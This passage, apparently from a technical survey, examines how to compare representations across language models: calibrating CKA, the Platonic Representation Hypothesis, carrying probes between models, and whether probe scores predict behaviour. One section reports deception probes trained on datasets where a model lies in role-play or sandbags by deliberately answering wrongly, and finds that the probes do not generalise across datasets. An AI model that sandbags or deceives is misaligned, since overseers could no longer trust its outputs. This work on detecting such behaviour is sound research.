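Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, which lowers the baseline. If they varied equally along 100 directions and not at all along the others, the baseline would be about 0.09 at any width.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two $n \times n$ tables. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so each text is similar only to itself. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and makes some smaller corrections, so that unrelated activations score about zero on average.

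Width also inflates CKA between models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two sets of activations that share part of their signal. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of texts stays fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows.

Depth makes the problem worse, because researchers often report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Gröger and colleagues tested this with pairs of synthetic models whose layers contained unrelated random numbers, using eight times as many dimensions as samples. The highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers in each model from 2 to 128, which raised the number of layer pairs from 4 to 16,384.

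### Calibrating similarity with shuffled texts

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use a permutation test like the one for a probe's best layer, but they shuffle texts instead of labels. They put one model's texts in a random order, using the same order at every layer, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other model's activations for the same texts. Then they recompute the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. After 200 shuffles, they sort the shuffled scores and the real one from lowest to highest and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$.

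The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the real score. A perfect match still gets 1, and anything at or below the threshold gets 0. Suppose two narrow models have a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.47, and two wide models have 0.90 with a threshold of 0.89. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so the wide pair looked much more similar before calibration and is less similar after it.

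Taking the maximum before calibrating matters, because the synthetic scores still rose with depth when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

### Does the Platonic Representation Hypothesis survive?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that the representations in vision models and language models become more similar as the language models improve.

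Gröger and colleagues repeated that experiment with 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. They compared three families of language model with five families of vision model, a total of 204 pairs, and took the highest similarity over layers. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. It also lowered the correlation for Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one set of activations fits another after the best rotation, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

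They conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but show little sign of converging on the overall geometry. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances also showed no similarity after calibration, so even nearby items don't seem to have matching distances across models. They call the claim that models converge on neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim because models can share neighbours without sharing the full geometry.

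Gröger and colleagues caution that similarity has no true scale to check a score against, so their results can show whether there is evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it. They also note that the shuffling treats the examples as interchangeable, which is wrong if the examples come in related groups. The language models in the experiment were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all released by 2023, and they weren't compared with each other.

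The researchers who proposed the original hypothesis do not seem to have published a rebuttal. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a news article from the Swiss university EPFL, Petersen reports that the team contacted them before publishing and that Brbić found their response "very constructive", but this is only one side's account.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenge the conclusion about global geometry. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. A calibrated maximum can hide real similarity. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.2, and another has a CKA of 0.7 with a threshold of 0.7. The first pair is clearly similar, with a calibrated score of 0.5. But the highest real score is 0.7 and the threshold for the maximum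 is at least 0.7, so the calibrated maximum is 0. Reporting calibrated scores at a few layers chosen in advance would avoid this.

Gröger and colleagues' main comparison also changes two things at once, because CKA is global and uses distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only the order of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these differences by measuring both relations and distances at local and global scales. Its conclusion, summarised in the subtitle "Structure over Geometry", is close to the Aristotelian view but extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

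### How similar are language models to each other?

Two comparisons with debiased CKA give very different answers. In the first, an independent researcher who was new to the field ran six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts and compared nine relative depths:

| Models | Highest debiased CKA | Average over layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
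| Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

None of 500 shuffles matched the real scores, so representations in models from different families have something in common, but far less than those in the two Llama models. The highest Llama score comes from the first layer, and is probably mostly due to the models' shared tokenizer and similar token embeddings.

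In the second comparison, Murphy and Brostow tested 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The average debiased CKA between families was about 0.76, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. Their measure of how activations affect the output gave a similar average of 0.78. This measure rose with size only up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

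A more likely reason is that they represented each of 1,456 common words by its average activation over many snippets of text, and averaging removes most of what is specific to one context. Models may relate words to each other in similar ways but differ much more in how they represent a particular passage. The comparison on prompts is probably more relevant to a probe that reads whole statements, though someone should repeat it on larger models.

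### Carrying a probe from one model to another

A more direct test is to train a probe on model A and use it on model B. This requires a map between their activations, which a researcher can fit on ordinary texts without labels:

$$h_A \approx M h_B + c$$

The score that A's probe $w_A$ would give is then

$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx (M^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + w_A \cdot c$$

so $M^\top w_A$ is the same probe expressed in B's activation space. The last term is the same for every text and doesn't affect AUROC.

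Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this in both directions between each pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $M$, and carried over probes for truthfulness and review sentiment. Measured by how far AUROC exceeds the chance level of 0.5, the carried probes did 81–91% as well as the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe that does 85% as well scores 0.90.

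The carried probes kept 65–79% of $d'$. The loss looks larger in $d'$ than in AUROC because the target models' own AUROCs were 0.96–0.98, close to the ceiling.

This is good evidence that the three models encode truthfulness and sentiment along corresponding directions. However, the maps explained only 13–47% of the variance in the activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so a probe can transfer well even if much of the two representations doesn't match. Sadeghi and Becker note that transfer doesn't show that the representations are identical. Difference-of-means steering directions also kept only 44–93% of their effect on the target model's behaviour. The twelve combinations of model pair and property aren't independent, because they involve only three models.

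In the comparison of small models, probes transferred much less well between model families. With a map fitted on general text, a probe for whether a news article is about sports was right 97% of the time when carried between the two Llama models, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained directly on the target. Between Gemma and Qwen, it was right only 71% of the time, and a sentiment probe was near chance. But this test covered only one pair of families. Accuracy also fell to 50% when the map was fitted on the news articles themselves, which suggests overfitting or a fault in the procedure.

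*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, a larger model in the same family. The moved probes nearly matched the larger model's own probes on eight datasets, but only after retraining on Pythia-160M. That retraining makes the result weaker evidence that the two models share a direction.

The map's flexibility also matters. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), each map between two models had up to $2048 \times 2048$ entries (about 4 million) and was fitted on only 128 items. The maps still picked the correct match from 32 options for 70–97% of held-out items, compared with 3% for guessing. This shows that the models share real structure, but choosing among 32 items requires much less precision than ranking true and false versions of the same statement.

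A rotation is a stricter test than ridge regression because it can't stretch some directions and shrink others to make two models fit. Murphy and Brostow fitted both kinds of map on 6,000 words and used them to transfer steering directions for 300 other words between models. They correlated the resulting changes in word probabilities with the changes produced by the target model's own directions. For maps between activations, the correlation was 0.81 with rotations and 0.89 with ridge regression, so most of what transferred didn't depend on stretching.

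### Agreement that comes from the data

If every model reads the same texts, the texts can make the models look alike. Suppose half of the texts are poems and half are computer code. Any competent model separates the two, so CKA will be high even if the models have little else in common. Shuffling the texts only within each group reveals this, because poems stay matched with poems and code with code. Shuffling all the texts together breaks that match and so misses the problem. Gröger and colleagues recommend the restricted shuffle for grouped data.

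Another independent test shows how shared datasets can mislead. It used three datasets from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, all with answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. In one, the model plays a role that may involve lying. In another, it may sandbag by deliberately giving wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The third concerns insider trading. The researcher ran five smaller models on these answers and trained a deception probe on each dataset, always at a point 27.5% of the way through the model's layers.

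Tested on held-out examples from the same dataset, the probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 in every model. Tested on a different dataset, they averaged 0.468. The role-playing probes did especially badly on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

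The standard errors are below 0.02, so chance can't explain these scores. Each of the five probes scored the honest answer as more deceptive in most pairs. The results are similar across the five models, probably because the probes all detect some feature of the role-playing dialogues whose relationship to deception is reversed in multiple-choice answers. Probes on larger Llama models did better within the role-playing dataset, with AUROCs of 0.863, 0.908 and 0.936, but the probe on the largest had the worst score on sandbagging.

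Adding a second dataset showed that the scores within each dataset don't establish that all five models share a direction for deception. Adding a sixth model would not have revealed this. The small models also read answers written by another model, so the test doesn't show how they represent their own deception.

Shared training data are harder to rule out, since most language models learn from much of the same web text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested models trained on one language each. It fitted a rotation between an English model and models for French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, then used it to carry facts, such as the capital of a country, from one model's activations into the other's. This moved the answer in the intended direction in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% when the activations came from the same model. Models can therefore develop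 matching representations without being trained on the same sentences, although translated articles could still account for part of the match.

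## Do models with higher probe scores behave differently?

A researcher can test this by treating each model as one observation with two measurements, the probe score for a property and how well the model's output reflects that property. For grammar, the second measurement could be the share of minimal pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

A raw correlation between the two can come from size alone. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), for example, found that probes for a model's later output became more accurate from 3B to 8B to 70B in Llama 3. Their accuracy would therefore correlate with almost anything else that improves with size in that family. If probe score $P$ and behaviour $B$ each have a correlation of 0.8 with log size $N$, they will have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with each other even if nothing else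 connects them. The partial correlation removes this part:

$$r_{PB \cdot N} = \frac{r_{PB} - r_{PN}\,r_{BN}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PN}^2)(1 - r_{BN}^2)}}$$

A raw correlation of 0.70 would shrink to $0.06/0.36$, or about 0.17.

With several families, a regression can adjust for both size and family:

$$B_i = a_f + \beta \log N_i + \gamma P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a_f$ is the starting level of model $i$'s family, and $\gamma$ shows whether the probe score predicts anything that size and family don't. The adjustment makes the estimate of $\gamma$ less precise. If size explains 64% of the variation in probe scores within families, the standard error of $\gamma$ is about 1.7 times what it would be if size and probe score were unrelated.

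Another test is to check whether a single model and its probe fail on the same examples. Because this test uses only one model, differences in size between models can't affect the result.

### Syntax probes on 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues measured both probe scores and behaviour. Their three probes recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, "prints" depends on "aggravate". The structural probe maps words to points whose squared distances match the number of links between them in the tree. The orthogonal probe does the same using a rotation and a rescaling of each dimension. The head-word probe identifies the word that each word depends on. They scored each probe by the share of links it got right and measured behaviour by accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

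They fitted a straight line to the 32 models, first with the syntax probe alone and then with their control probe for word meaning as a second predictor:

| Probe | Slope | $p$ | Adjusted $R^2$ | Slope with control | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.21 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.27 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 1.00 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.70 |

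A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more links tends to be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. None of the slopes is significant.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regressions for each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. After correction for multiple tests, the structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy only on agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. They doubt even this result, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although its training task was unrelated to them.

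The test within models used four difficult BLiMP datasets and looked at the one link between words that should decide each pair. For example, the link between "prints" and "aggravate" determines whether the verb needs an "s". For most models, the structural probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of examples in three of the four datasets. This is close to chance, since a probe and a model that are each independently right 60% of the time would match on 52% of examples.

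They conclude that syntactic probing "fails to robustly reveal a model's latent syntactic knowledge" and that researchers should rely on tests of behaviour.

### Could noise or a narrow range hide a relation?

The regressions alone don't justify such a strong conclusion. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57, so the true relation could be fairly strong. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 32 models would get a significant result only about 39% of the time.

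The models also differed little. Their structural probe scores were mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, and their BLiMP accuracies between about 0.78 and 0.86. Halving the spread of probe scores would lower a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. It wouldn't shrink the slope of BLiMP accuracy against probe score, so the slope is the better measure. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. Even at the upper end, a model with a probe score of 0.80 would be expected to score only 4.5 points higher on BLiMP than one with a probe score of 0.65.

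Noise in the probe scores lowers the correlation with behaviour and flattens the slope. The structural and head-word scores have a rank correlation of 0.52 across models. If they were two equally noisy measurements of the same quantity, correcting the observed correlation of 0.28 for noise would give a true correlation of about $0.28/\sqrt{0.52} = 0.39$. But the two probes may measure partly different things, in which case this correction is too large.

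The regressions include no term for size or family, but this is unlikely to explain the weak result, because the omission would usually make a relation look stronger. Mixing architectures is a more plausible explanation. The set contains 21 GPT-type models and 11 of older designs, such as RoBERTa and T5, for which Agarwal and colleagues had to compute sentence probabilities differently. A regression on the 21 GPT-type models alone would show whether this matters.

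The test within models is stronger evidence, because a narrow range of scores across models can't explain why a probe and a model fail on different sentences. It still doesn't show that models lack syntactic trees. A model could represent a tree in a way these probes miss, or choose the right verb without building one.

### Problem difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell used maths problems from AMC and GSM8K, and programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. All 60 of their models are versions of Qwen or Llama.

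| Problems | Source of labels | Best correlation | Size exponent $\alpha$ | Cut in the gap to 1 with tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Humans | 0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Codeforces | Humans | 0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

They infer that models encode what humans find difficult better than what language models find difficult. But their comparison changes the problems as well as the labels, and GSM8K's school word problems may vary less in difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same activations, taken before the model starts its answer. The correlations were 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40–0.64 for the model's own success rate. So a probe can predict human difficulty very well from a model's activations, while predicting much less accurately which problems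 the model will get wrong.

Probe scores in Lugoloobi and Russell's results also don't seem to rise with mathematical skill. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which have extra training in mathematics, score lower on AMC difficulty than Qwen2.5-Instruct models at all three shared sizes (0.832 against 0.851 at 1.5B, 0.842 against 0.847 at 7B, and 0.860 against 0.880 at 72B). The differences are small, and among the base models neither version scores consistently higher.

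Lugoloobi and Russell found a different result within one training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on maths problems, which raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, and probed it after every step. After removing the linear effect of the training step from both probe score and accuracy, they found that checkpoints with higher probe scores for human difficulty had higher accuracy ($p < 0.001$), while those with higher probe scores for model-derived difficulty had lower accuracy ($p = 0.022$).

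These $p$-values are probably too small, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Accuracy also peaked at step 43 of 67, so its trend was curved, and subtracting a straight line leaves part of it in the data. Several runs with different seeds would give better evidence, but the researchers had the resources for only one.

### Numbers that models can compare but not name

The widest gap between probes and behaviour comes from a study in which all the models are about the same size. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" They also trained a probe at the last token of the question to predict the answer. In the last two columns, they first fine-tuned the models on such questions:

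| Model | Own answer (%) | Probe (%) | Own answer, fine-tuned (%) | Own answer, fine-tuned with probe loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
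| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the probe beat the models' own answers by 29 to 48 percentage points. Part of the gap is due to the prompt, which contained one worked example with the larger number second. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always answered with the first. All the models did better with more examples, up to about five.

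Across the seven models, the probe scores in the table correlate at 0.45 with the models' own answers, with a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.90. Yuchi and colleagues found a much stronger correlation when they averaged probe scores over the first three layers. They suggest that information has to be available early for later layers to use it. Their explanation is plausible, but with seven models and many possible choices of layers, one choice could easily give a strong correlation by chance.

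To test whether better representations cause better answers, they fine-tuned each model on 8,000 comparisons in two ways. One used only the ordinary training loss on the written answer. The other added the loss of a probe attached 90% of the way through the layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

The second term pushes the model to make the comparison easier to read from its activations. It raised average accuracy by a further 3.2 points. About half of that gain comes from DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, and Llama-3.1's accuracy fell slightly.

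Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But both losses train the model on the same answers to the same questions, so the added loss may have helped just by giving the model a second training signal. Training with a probe for something irrelevant, such as the number of digits, would rule out a general benefit from any added loss, but not the benefit of a second signal about the same answers. They did not test the causal claim directly by changing the representation while the model answers.

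### What intervention adds, and how to compare it across models

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows that a probe can do well on a model that never shows the behaviour it is meant to predict. A probe on a 70B model predicted which prompts would derail the model's responses with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which never gave derailed responses, because the prompts that cause them tend to be more ambiguous. This is a good reason to steer a model along the probe's direction as well as probing it.

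The usual intervention adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activations:

$$h' = h + c\,w$$

The same $c$ can steer two models by very different amounts. Suppose $w$ is the probe's weights, as in Lugoloobi and Russell's steering experiment. If another model had activations ten times larger, an equivalent probe would have weights a tenth as large, and the same $c$ would move the activations a hundredth as far relative to their length.

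Rescaling helps, but there are several ways to do it. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of an activation vector | 50 | 500 |
| Standard deviation along the probe direction | 2 | 5 |
| Distance between the class averages | 4 | 10 |

A shift of 4 moves model A's activations by 8% of their length, which is also the distance between its two class averages. In model B, a shift of 40 is needed to match the 8%, but that is four times the distance between its class averages and probably far outside the activations it normally produces. A shift of 10 is enough to match the distance between averages. A researcher could find that steering works better in model B than in model A when shifts are matched by percentage of length, and worse when they are matched by distance between averages.

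The distance between class averages is usually the more sensible unit for measuring a shift, because a shift of one unit then has the same meaning in each model. The effect still depends on how many tokens the researcher steers and on the layer, since a shift in a late layer leaves few layers to respond to it.

Researchers can also set the steering strength by its effect. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models at three strengths and had an external judge pick which of two responses came from steering towards the high end of a concept. With 20 pairs of responses per strength, the judge's accuracy has a standard error of up to 0.11. That may be precise enough to show that steering works in a model, but not to match strengths between models. Once strengths are matched by effect, the size of that effect can no longer show which model relies more on the direction.

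A fairer comparison would plot the effect at many strengths against the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text, such as the rise in perplexity, and repeat this with random directions of the same length. This would show which model's behaviour changes most for a given amount of damage. A weak effect still wouldn't prove that a model doesn't use the information, because the model may also encode it along another direction. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which erasing the information a probe had found changed behaviour, but not reliably across models or probes.

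### Do probes reveal knowledge that models don't express?

The best argument that models with higher probe scores behave differently is that a model's output is an imperfect measure of what it has computed. Llama-2 scored at chance on number comparisons because it copied a position from the prompt, so its score is little evidence of whether it can compare numbers. Sentence probability is also an indirect measure of grammar, because it depends partly on how common the words are. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, probes trained on artificially damaged sentences separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did on three English benchmarks, and their scores correlated only weakly with probability.

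Li and Kim found that the advantage of probes over output probabilities depends on model size. On minimal pairs, their probes ranged from 13.4 percentage points worse than probabilities to 6.9 points better, and the difference correlated with log model size (r = 0.79). They argue that some grammatical information in the activations is not reflected in the output probabilities, so judging a model by probabilities alone can underestimate it.

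Part of a probe's lead can come from the choice of behavioural measure, though. On single Dutch sentences, the English-trained probe on Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.63 for probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, where the two sentences share most of their words, probability was slightly better (86% against 84%). With differences in vocabulary removed, the model's output reflected the grammar about as well as the probe did.

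The main objection is that the probe may do part of the comparison itself. If the last token encodes the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and find the larger, even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating each number with a separate probe and comparing the estimates. For numbers within about 15% of each other, this method did no better than guessing. A probe that predicted the larger number directly did much better overall in four of the seven models, which suggests that those four do make the comparison. In the other three, subtraction by the probe remains a good explanation.

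Probes can also learn cues that hold only in their training data. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for the size of decimal numbers explained only 56% of the variance when they tested it on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% on decimals. A probe trained on both explained over 99%. For language proficiency, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report that average agreement fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of essays to 0.379 on new ones. A probe that works on only one format is weak evidence that the model has general knowledge it fails to express. The same doubt applies to the gap between probe scores and answers about evaluation awareness.

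The amount of training differs too. The number-comparison probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the model saw one example in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions, the average gap between the original probe and the model's answers shrank from 39 points to 5. The activations therefore contained useful information that the models could learn to use with a little training. But probe scores correlated only weakly (0.28) with accuracy after fine-tuning, although seven models are too few to rule out a strong relation.
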